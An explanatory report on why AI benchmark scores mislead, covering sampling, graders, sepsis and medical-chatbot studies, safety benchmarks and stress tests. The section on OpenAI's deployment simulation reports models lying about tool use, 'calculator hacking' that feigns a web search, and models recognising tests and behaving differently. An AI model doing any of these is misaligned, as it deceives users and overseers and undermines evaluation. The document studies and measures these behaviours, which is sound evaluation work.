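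For comparing pipelines, the firm should look at the grader's two error rates separately. The second grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If those rates are the same for every pipeline, a real difference of 5 points between two pipelines shows up as one of 3 points, but in the right direction. Trouble starts when they differ. Suppose pipeline C is right 90% of the time and D 85%, but D writes its wrong answers so smoothly that the grader passes 70% of them:

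C: (0.90 × 90) + (0.10 × 30) = 84.0

D: (0.85 × 90) + (0.15 × 70) = 87.0

The grader gives the worse pipeline the higher score, so an engineer who used this score for tuning would select for wrong answers that read smoothly. The firm can detect the problem only if the expert has graded enough wrong answers from both C and D. With 20 wrong answers, a measured catch rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

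Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement to expect from a grader. The amount of disagreement depends on how strictly agreement is defined. Bommarito cites a comparison of catalogue entries for 465,187 works. Cataloguers shared at least one broad heading for 93.3% of the works but chose identical sets of headings for only 39.4%. A grader that reproduced one cataloguer's exact choices 40% of the time might be about as good as a second cataloguer.

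Changing the grader's prompt can invalidate its comparison with the expert. When Bommarito asked four language models to sort documents into 21 subjects, one model's score changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 depending on the prompt and other settings. Those models were classifying documents rather than marking answers, but a grader that prompts a language model could be just as sensitive. The firm should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the grader's prompt or model.

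### The best parts in one pipeline

Suppose the firm has good scores for each step on its own contracts. The document reader gets the relevant clause right for 95% of questions, the search step finds it for 90%, and the language model answers correctly 92% of the time when it has the right text. If the failures are unrelated, the pipeline answers 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 79%, of the questions correctly. If the search step tends to miss the same clauses that the document reader misreads, the total is higher. The firm can't tell from the step scores alone whether the failures overlap, and the calculation also assumes that each step performs as well inside the pipeline as it did in its own test.

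*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of that assumption failing for kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of a neural network on a graphics processor. Measurement in this field is unusually exact. AI agents can write faster kernels, and the usual test runs each one alone, checks its output and times it.

In one case, an agent's kernel for an image model was substantially faster than the original in an isolated test but made the full model slower. The test used new data each time, which the processor had to fetch from main memory, and the kernel saved time by reducing that delay. The full model had little of this delay because the previous layer had just produced the data, so it was still in the processor's fast cache.

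Another kernel had a bug that made it read past the end of its data. It passed when tested in isolation because the neighbouring memory happened to be readable, but inside the full model the same read could land in forbidden memory and crash the program.

A third kernel was correct and fast, but it sped up only the first of the two phases in which a language model works. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The kernel might be fine for a pipeline that reads ten pages of contract and replies with one sentence, but it would be nearly useless for one that writes long letters from short instructions.

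Zeng and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't report how often they occur. To avoid them, their system installs each new kernel in the full model and keeps it only if the output is still correct and the whole model runs faster. It still uses isolated tests to discard poor candidates quickly. The system sped up all ten language models they tried, but they mostly compare it with unoptimised code, not with kernels chosen by isolated tests alone, so it is unknown how much testing inside the model helps.

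Their results also show that a large gain in one part can produce a smaller gain in the whole. On an A100 processor, a kernel for the central component of the RecurrentGemma model family was 6.85 times as fast as the original on its own task. The family's two complete models became 1.83 and 1.24 times as fast, because everything outside the improved parts took as long as before. Accuracy gains are limited in a similar way. If the accounting firm's pipeline gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and only 4 of those failures come from the search step, a perfect embedding model can fix at most 4.

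Steps in a document pipeline can also suit each other badly. In this invented example, reader P and embedding model M each lead their own leaderboard, and the figures are the share of contract questions that the whole pipeline answers correctly:

| | Embedding model M | Embedding model N |
|---|---|---|
| Reader P | 71% | 78% |
| Reader Q | 76% | 74% |

Document reader P preserves tables by adding formatting codes to the text. Embedding model M handles plain prose best but works poorly with the codes, while embedding model N can use them. P and M each won their leaderboard, but together they make the worst of the four pipelines. Changing one part at a time doesn't always help either. An engineer who starts with reader Q and M gets a lower score if she switches only the reader or only the embedding model, so she stops at 76% and never tries P with N.

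Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With five candidates each for the reader, the embedding model and the language model, there are 125 possible pipelines. If the firm first tests the components separately and keeps two of each, eight pipelines remain, few enough to run from scanned page to final answer on the same set of contract questions.

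## Medical and safety tests compared with real use

If the accounting firm's pipeline misreads a notice period, the firm pays for a few more months of cleaning. Errors in medicine and AI safety can do far more harm. Researchers in both fields have compared systems' test results with what happened once hospitals or the public used them, and some have traced the causes of the differences.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

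Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. A common measure for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

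Epic's internal documentation gave its sepsis prediction model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and got an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that in their test the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. There were 2,552 cases, so it missed about 1,700.

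University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers considered imprecise and not what matters to a hospital or its patients. Part of the gap between the two sets of results therefore came from different definitions of sepsis, and reweighting the patients could not have removed that part.

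Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that another reason is the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a sepsis prediction can count as correct without giving anyone new information.

Performance also varies widely between hospitals. The AUC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, meaning chance explains almost none of the variation between them. With results this varied, a hospital would have been unwise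 to rely on the pooled figure either.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits and did worse at every site. The study can't show how much local fine-tuning contributed to the improvement, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed the earlier methodological problems. As of August 2025, over 100 organisations were still using the first version.

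A hospital can't tell from a good AUC what score should trigger an alert. To catch 60% of the cases in the study, Michigan had to flag every patient who scored 14 or more out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to flag only those who scored 37 or more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases.

How useful an alarm is also depends on how common sepsis is. At MetroHealth in Ohio, that 60% threshold set off false alarms for about 4% of the patients without sepsis. Only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, so only about one in five flagged patients had it. With the same error rates and the Oregon site's 6.4% sepsis rate, about one in two flagged patients would have had it.

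The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches at most 42% of all sepsis cases.

### People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

The sepsis model reads its inputs from hospital records, whereas a medical chatbot has only what a worried person thinks to type. Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues studied the difference this makes in a randomised trial, which the University of Oxford summarises in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

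Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them scenarios to act on as if the symptoms were their own. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Everyone had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do next, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance.

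Given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Study* (2026). People using the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a step. They did worse at naming the condition than the control group did, as one of the researchers, a family doctor, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

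The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. People often left out details or got them wrong. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. One person with symptoms of bleeding on the brain reported the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model suggested lying down in a dark room.

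More information was lost after the model replied. The chatbots often mentioned the right condition but mixed it with poor suggestions, and people didn't always notice or remember it. A test that used people's real messages and graded the chatbot's replies would have measured the effect of vague descriptions but missed this second loss. A realistic test has to include the person, because the final output is the person's decision.

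The trial's organisers also compared its results with those of standard tests that involve no human users, and report that models that did well on those tests faltered with people. Exam questions poorly predicted how models would perform with people, and so, apparently, did conversations in which another model plays the patient. The doctor writing in Business Standard says models often do extremely well in such simulations.

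Simulated users can differ from real ones in ways that are hard to see in a single conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated and real customers of a company's AI agents. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of the real conversations, compared with 22.4% of the simulated ones. Yet human judges mistook 15 of 50 simulated conversations for real ones. The simulation correctly ranked the best and worst of four versions of an agent but swapped the middle two.

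The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024 and are several generations old. Newer ones may ask better questions or state the most urgent possibility more clearly, and either could narrow the gap. The doctor responds that studies of patient triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain, but the article gives no figures for them. The trial's percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The two ways of losing information probably still exist, but the trial can't show how much information each one loses now.

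The participants also weren't ill. They were retelling a written case. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written case can include, but may also be frightened or confused. The trial was much closer to real use than an exam is, but it still differed from real use.

### Harmful requests and ordinary chat

Safety benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared their prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security firm.

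The comparison turns each prompt into a list of numbers in two ways. TF-IDF counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to rare ones, so prompts that share unusual words count as similar. The other method is a neural embedding, like the ones the accounting firm's search step uses. Under either method, a similarity near 1 means two prompts are nearly the same, and one near 0 means they have little in common.

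| | TF-IDF | Neural embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts compared with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts compared with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were thus more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Any collection on a narrow subject would show a similar gap. Five hundred questions about baking, for example, would also resemble one another more than they resembled general chat. Measured by the sliced Wasserstein distance (a relative of the sand-moving distance that Sun and colleagues used for difficulty), the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, which makes it harder to treat them as two samples of the same kind of prompt.

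According to Kaur, the measurements don't show that AdvBench or HarmBench misses real attacks. The queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from ordinary use, and few ordinary users ask for help with a crime. A benchmark of attacks could therefore differ greatly from ordinary chat and still resemble what attackers type, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

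They do show that the failure rate on these benchmarks can't be taken as the failure rate in ordinary use. Even a perfect score doesn't limit the failure rate in use unless we assume something about how the benchmark inputs relate to real ones. A model could fail on a kind of request that the benchmark never includes, just as the accounting firm's benchmark included no handwriting.

### Rerunning past conversations

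A company can measure how often its chatbot misbehaves by sampling real conversations, but an unreleased model has no such conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote about a way around this problem, which they called production evaluations and now call deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests its forecasts.

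They take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. A language model grader checks each reply for a list of unwanted behaviours, such as hateful content or lying about having used a tool. The share of replies with a given behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same grader checks its real replies, so anyone with access to the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

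The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across 20 behaviours and three forecast releases. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or about 7. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because the rates span an enormous range.

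The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

They also compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours and had no significant advantage overall. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8. Developers most want to know about these behaviours, but they can't identify them until after the release.

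Only some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were registered before the release. The researchers then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected some errors in the comparison figures. Most developers disclose less than this, but the company was still testing its own method on its own private data.

The researchers separated the effect of changing inputs from the effect of differences between the test software and the live service. Inputs might have changed between releases because people may use a new model differently. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply both to conversations people had had with GPT-5.2 and to conversations they had had with GPT-5.4. To measure the effect of the software differences, they reran GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared its new replies with its real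 ones. The software differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Using inputs a few months old caused less error, because they matched the new ones fairly well.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that older public conversations did worse than recent private ones but still had some predictive value. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains little such work.

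Real conversations also help in safety testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of rerun ones as tests. For conventional tests, including SWE-bench, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Estimating frequency and searching for failures

OpenAI also uses a deliberately hard test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. For GPT-5.4, its results look very different from those in use:

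| Unwanted content | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The failure rate for violence was over a thousand times higher on the hard prompts than in real use. Sexual content was eight times as common as violence in real use, although the model failed less than half as often on the hard prompts about it. In its system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI warns that the error rates on the hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Extremist content also became more common in real use than it had been with GPT-5.2, which the hard prompts could not have predicted because neither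 model failed any of those about extremism.

Estimating how often a failure occurs requires a representative sample. Challenging Prompts is a stress test, which looks for possible failures using inputs chosen because they are likely to cause trouble. Its 16.9% failure rate is useful for checking whether the next model handles those prompts better, but it is almost no use for estimating how many users will see violent content.

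The medical studies differ in the same way. The sepsis validation included nearly every adult patient over a period of months, so a hospital can use it to estimate how many alarms its staff would face. The Oxford scenarios ranged from colds to brain haemorrhages, but not in proportion to how common each condition is. The 34.5% is therefore evidence that chatbots can fail people, including in emergencies, but not an estimate of how often they fail the public.

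Representative samples become impractical when a harm is rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, the chance that a sample of 520, the size of AdvBench, contains no failure at all is 0.999 to the power of 520, or 59%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 3 divided by the failure rate:

| Failure rate | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
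| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur uses these figures both to defend and to criticise benchmarks. A set of 520 clean results is strong evidence that a harm occurs in fewer than 1% of requests. This calculation assumes that each request is an independent trial, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases, so 520 of them may provide no more information than 200 or 300 unrelated ones.

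OpenAI says the rarest failures its simulation can practically detect occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a run of one million. A service with a billion conversations would still produce about 100 such failures, and even one may be unacceptable if it involves help with a weapon.

A good stress test can provide evidence about rare harms with far fewer trials than a passive benchmark. In Kaur's example, an expert's campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of 9, because the campaign fails against 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. If dangerous models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, a passive benchmark would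 need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers therefore need to know how often the attacks succeed against models they consider acceptable, as well as against dangerous ones, and that is difficult to measure.

Stress tests and representative samples may still rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had a language model judge the replies of 15 models to WildChat prompts, and compared the ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations. Eleven models were in both rankings, and 53 of their 55 pairs were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chat reveals something about how a model behaves under pressure, or whether Petri's total score depends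 mostly on common faults, such as making things up. In the second case, the agreement shows little about serious faults.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then reweighting the results, as the accounting firm did with its scans. Suppose a filter flags one conversation in 10,000 as touching on a dangerous subject. The company reruns 10,000 flagged conversations and finds 20 serious failures, a rate of 0.2%. Such failures then occur in about one conversation in 5 million overall, and a plain random sample would have needed some 15 million reruns to be likely to find even one. The estimate covers only conversations the filter catches, so it would miss dangerous advice given in reply to an innocent question about cleaning products.

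## How to build and maintain a representative test set

OpenAI could forecast how often a new model would misbehave because it had a stock of real conversations to rerun. The accounting firm can use a few hundred pages of its own mail to answer most of the questions that the public benchmark left open. *More than Marketing?* (2024) found that people who make decisions about products and policy often consider public benchmarks insufficient, so they build internal ones or look for other evidence. They could rule out a model because of a low public score, but they did not necessarily use one that scored well.

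### The decision and the inputs it concerns

The firm should write down the decision the test will inform before it collects any pages, because that decision determines what to measure. To choose between pipelines A and B, it needs the difference in their accuracy. To plan how many clerks to keep, it needs B's actual error rate. If it wants to let B pay invoices without a clerk checking them, it needs to know how often B misreads the amount on large invoices, and accuracy on delivery notes hardly matters.

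GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how a team evaluated a language model meant to remove false alarms from GitHub's scans for passwords and keys published in code by accident. A missed password does more harm than an unnecessary alert, so the team set a limit in advance on how many real credentials the system could miss. The team rejected any version that exceeded this limit, however many false alarms it removed. Speed, cost and reliability also had to be acceptable.

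The next step is to define the population, meaning all the inputs that the decision concerns. For the firm, this is every page its suppliers will send next year, and it has to use pages from the past twelve months as a substitute. The population should include pages that clerks now type in by hand if the firm plans to give those to the pipeline.

A test set represents only a particular population. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) looked for small groups of datasets that rank models in the same order as a large benchmark. For one benchmark, five well-chosen datasets gave nearly the same order as all 112, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Using the five saves a lot of computing, but they represent the benchmark and could be as far from anyone's real inputs as the benchmark is.

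### Drawing the sample

The firm numbers every document in its incoming mail log and picks test documents at random. Using the latest 400 pages would miss the December rush, and asking clerks for pages they remember would turn up mostly ones that went wrong. The firm should sample from the log rather than the pipeline's output, because pages that crashed the document reader produced no output. CursorBench may also leave out inputs that produced no output.

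Pages from the same invoice come from the same printer and copier, so B will often misread several of them together. If the firm draws 100 four-page invoices, and errors on pages of the same invoice have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 pages carry only as much information as about 210 unrelated pages (400 / (1 + 3 × 0.3)). The firm learns more by taking one page from each of 400 invoices, unless B needs the whole invoice to make sense of a page.

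The firm should also leave messy inputs as they are in the test set, such as a page with a crooked receipt stapled over its corner. GitHub's model sometimes assessed the wrong string because another one nearby looked more like a password. A test set with only one suspicious string in each example would have hidden this failure.

### Rare and costly inputs

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 2% of the firm's pages are credit notes, in which a supplier gives money back. If B mistakes one for an invoice, the firm pays money it should have received. A random sample of 400 pages would contain about eight credit notes, too few to measure B's accuracy on them reliably.

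The solution is to divide the log into strata, draw more from the rare one, and weight the results back to the real shares. The firm could label 100 credit notes and 300 other pages. If B reads 60 of the credit notes and 240 of the others correctly, the raw score is 300 out of 400, or 75%, which is too low because the sample contains far too many credit notes. The weighted score is

(0.02 × 60) + (0.98 × 80) = 79.6%

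| | Random sample of 400 | 100 credit notes and 300 other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Credit notes in the sample | about 8 | 100 |
| Standard error of accuracy on credit notes | 17 points | 4.9 points |
| Standard error of overall accuracy | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |

The overall estimate gets slightly worse, but the estimate for credit notes improves from useless to fairly good. This is usually worth it if errors on the rare pages are expensive. If a misread credit note costs the firm £500 and any other misread page costs £10, the errors in 1,000 pages would cost about £4,000 for credit notes and £1,960 for everything else, so credit notes would account for two-thirds of the cost despite being 2% of the pages.

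The firm has to sort the log before it is labelled, so it needs a simple rule, such as searching the text for "credit". The rule will miss some credit notes, but this does not bias the overall score if the firm counts each page in the stratum where the rule put it and weights each stratum by its share of the log. The missed notes fall in the other stratum, where the random draw picks up a few of them.

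The reason to stratify the sample is to see where B fails. Without oversampling, stratifying does little to make the overall figure more precise. If the firm drew exactly 120 clean pages, 200 scans and 80 tables to match its real mix, the standard error would still be 2.0 points.

### Who labels, and how

The person who labels a page decides what counts as correct, so that person should know the work. In his talk *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) tells teams to insist on such a labeller and not pass the job to someone else. He also recommends pass or fail labels over a scale of one to five. At the firm, a bookkeeper could do the labelling.

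The clerks' past decisions are unreliable labels, because a clerk may press "approve" without reading the page. GitHub had a similar problem. It had a large supply of labels from developers closing alerts, but a developer might close one because the alarm was false, because they had replaced the password, because they accepted the risk, or just to get on with their work. GitHub's team reviewed the important and ambiguous cases by hand.

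The bookkeeper should read each page before seeing the pipeline's output, and shouldn't know which pipeline produced an answer. A second person should label some of the same pages. If the labels are wrong on 2% of pages at random, B's true accuracy of 79.4% will appear as 78.2%, and a bigger sample won't correct this. Disagreements between the two labellers may come from carelessness or from a rule that nobody has written down yet.

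If the firm also uses an automatic grader, it should check the grader against the expert's labels. Husain suggests labelling 100 outputs, setting some aside while writing the grader's prompt, and testing the grader on those. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that software for building such graders rarely separates the outputs used to write the prompt from those used to test the grader. A hundred outputs is a reasonable start, but B would get only about 20 of them wrong, too few to measure well the share of B's mistakes the grader catches. The firm can improve the check with little extra work by adding more of B's known mistakes.

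### How many pages the firm needs

For a random sample,

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of inputs)

With B's real accuracy of 79.4% and 400 pages, this gives a standard error of √(0.794 × 0.206 / 400), or about 2.0 points. The benchmark's score for B is 5.8 points too high, however many pages the benchmark has. A random sample of only 49 pages from the firm's own mail, perhaps half a day's labelling, has a standard error of 5.8 points, so it measures B's accuracy about as well as the largest possible version of that benchmark.

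The comparison depends on the size of the mismatch. A benchmark that was only 1 point off would be as good as a test set of about 1,600 of the firm's own pages. But the firm can't find out how far off its benchmark is without labelling some of those pages.

The benchmark is even worse for choosing between A and B, because it ranks the wrong pipeline first. If the two pipelines disagree on about a quarter of pages, as in the test below, testing on 17 random pages would identify the better one about three times in four (with ties decided by coin toss), and testing on 100 would do so about 97% of the time.

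The firm should run both pipelines on the same pages. Suppose it does this with 400:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 257 | 35 |
| A wrong | 60 | 48 |

The pages that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, so B's lead is (60 − 35) / 400, or 6.25 points. The standard error is

√(60 + 35 − (60 − 35)² / 400) / 400 = 2.4 points

and the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 11 points. The firm can be fairly confident that B is better on its mail, but not by how much. The real lead in this example, 8.9 points, is well inside the interval.

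If the firm had instead tested A on 400 pages and B on another 400, with the same accuracies, the interval would have run from 0.4 to 12.1 points, and the firm would have had to label twice as many pages. Pairing helps because the two pipelines often fail on the same pages. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show that pairing is not guaranteed to be more efficient in theory, but they found that it generally was when they compared machine translation systems.

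Close contests need many more pages. If the pipelines still disagree on 95 pages in 400, the firm needs roughly these numbers for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero:

| Real difference in accuracy | Pages needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 180 |
| 5 points | 740 |
| 2 points | 4,650 |
| 1 point | 18,600 |

Few firms will label 18,600 pages to confirm a one-point difference between two pipelines. For this firm, one point is 100 pages a month, so it can skip the labeling and choose the cheaper pipeline.

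### Combining a few labels with many automatic grades

The firm has labels for 400 pages, but a grader can mark all 10,000 of the month's pages overnight. Using the grader's marks alone would be a mistake, however many there are. In the earlier example of pipelines C and D, the grader put D ahead by 3 points although C was better. With 10,000 grades for each pipeline, that false lead has a standard error of about half a point, so it would almost certainly be statistically significant.

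Arawjo warns researchers never to run such tests on raw grader scores. High agreement with people does not prevent false findings. In his simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". He also gives an example of a real grader that was in "substantial agreement" with human raters but produced a highly significant result that was entirely false.

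Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the grades without trusting them. Gao and colleagues give the general formula, which for the firm amounts to

estimate = expert's accuracy on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other pages − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the expert finds that B read 79% of the 400 pages correctly. The grader passes 76% of those pages and 78% of the other 9,600. This suggests that the 400 pages happened to be slightly harder than the rest, so the firm should raise its estimate a little. The size of the increase is the 2-point difference multiplied by λ, the weight given to the grader. A λ of 0.54 is about right for a grader that passes 90% of correct pages and 30% of wrong ones, and it raises the estimate by 0.54 × 2 points, to 80.1%.

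An overly generous grader scores both groups of pages too high, so its bias cancels out. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average however poor the grader is. Even a grader that tends to give low marks to good work can help, because the firm can use a negative λ.

The saving depends on how closely the grades follow the expert's labels. When there are many more graded pages than labelled ones, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between grades and labels. For the grader above, that share is 0.34. The standard error falls from 2.0 points to about 1.7. Without the grades, the firm would have had to label about 590 pages instead of 400 to get the same result.

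For comparing two pipelines, the relevant correlation is between the expert's difference in marks for the two pipelines and the grader's difference. This is often a harder test. If C and D make unrelated mistakes, their grader would save only about 12% of the labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2.

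The method needs a labelled sample that represents the graded pages. If the labels date from spring and a new copier arrives in summer, the correction will be wrong. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of the method to AI testing also assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this. GitHub uses its grader for triage, so clear cases go through automatically and people review the uncertain and important ones. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but the reviewed cases are harder than average, so the firm could not put them into the formula above as if they were a random sample. GitHub's team also samples some of the confident cases to look for systematic errors. If a firm picks these at random and records each case's chance of selection, it can weight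 the results to account for how the cases were selected.

With few labels, λ becomes unreliable. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels, a limit he describes as only loosely informed by his simulations. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) adapts the method to strata. The method treats the expert's labels as the truth, so it can't correct for the expert's mistakes.

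### Before any logs exist

A new pipeline has no logs, but inputs like those it will receive may already exist. The firm has boxes of mail from the years before it used any AI. For the pipeline that answers questions about contracts, the firm can collect the questions that staff emailed to the contracts manager. People may write differently to software than to a colleague, but the emails still show what staff need to know and roughly how often they need it.

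If there are no real inputs to collect, someone has to invent them. Husain warns that asking a language model for 50 test questions produces 50 generic ones. He suggests guessing which properties of an input might make the pipeline fail, varying them systematically, turning each combination into a realistic question, and reviewing the results. For contracts, the firm might vary the type of contract (four kinds), the number of amendments (none, one or several) and whether the contract contains the answer, which makes 24 combinations. GitHub also wrote examples for rare cases, such as placeholder passwords in test code, but used them only to supplement realistic data.

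An invented test set shows whether a pipeline can handle each combination, but the firm has only guessed how often each one occurs. The wording may also be unrealistic, as it was for the simulated customers in *Screen Before You Serve*. The firm should therefore check the set as soon as real questions arrive. It can sort the first 100 into its 24 combinations, compare each combination's share and the questions' lengths with those in the invented set, and closely examine any question that fits nowhere. If all 100 fit, the kinds of question the firm failed to imagine probably make up less than 3% of real use in total, by the same calculation as for rare failures.

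The first users may not be typical, especially if they volunteered for a trial. The firm should repeat the check after a few months and replace invented questions with real ones as it labels them.

### Keeping the set honest

Once the engineer uses the firm's own pages to improve B, she is optimizing for accuracy on those pages. If she tries 20 new prompts that are no better than the old one, and each changes the result on a random tenth of the 400 pages, the best will appear to gain about 3 points by luck. This does much less harm than tuning on the mismatched benchmark, since real improvements will show up too, but the reported score will still be too high.

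The usual defence is to keep two sets. The engineer can use the development set as often as she likes, preferably with a rule like the Ladder, which ignores small gains. Someone else keeps the final set and uses it only to make decisions, such as whether to replace the live version. If the pipeline scores poorly on the final set, the engineer may not tune it against that set, because doing so would turn the final set into a second development set.

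GitHub's team reruns its offline test after every meaningful change, changes one major thing at a time, and records the versions of the prompt, model, data and settings. A new model needs to be tested even when it is supposed to be better. Yan's *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* describes how Voiceflow found a 10% drop in performance on its own tests when it upgraded from an early version of GPT-3.5 to a later one.

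The inputs also change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops on how organisations monitor AI systems after launch. It reports wide agreement that tests before launch are not enough, and that what people learn while a system is in use should feed back into those tests. But good practice is still at an early stage, and experts disagree about basic questions such as how often to check.

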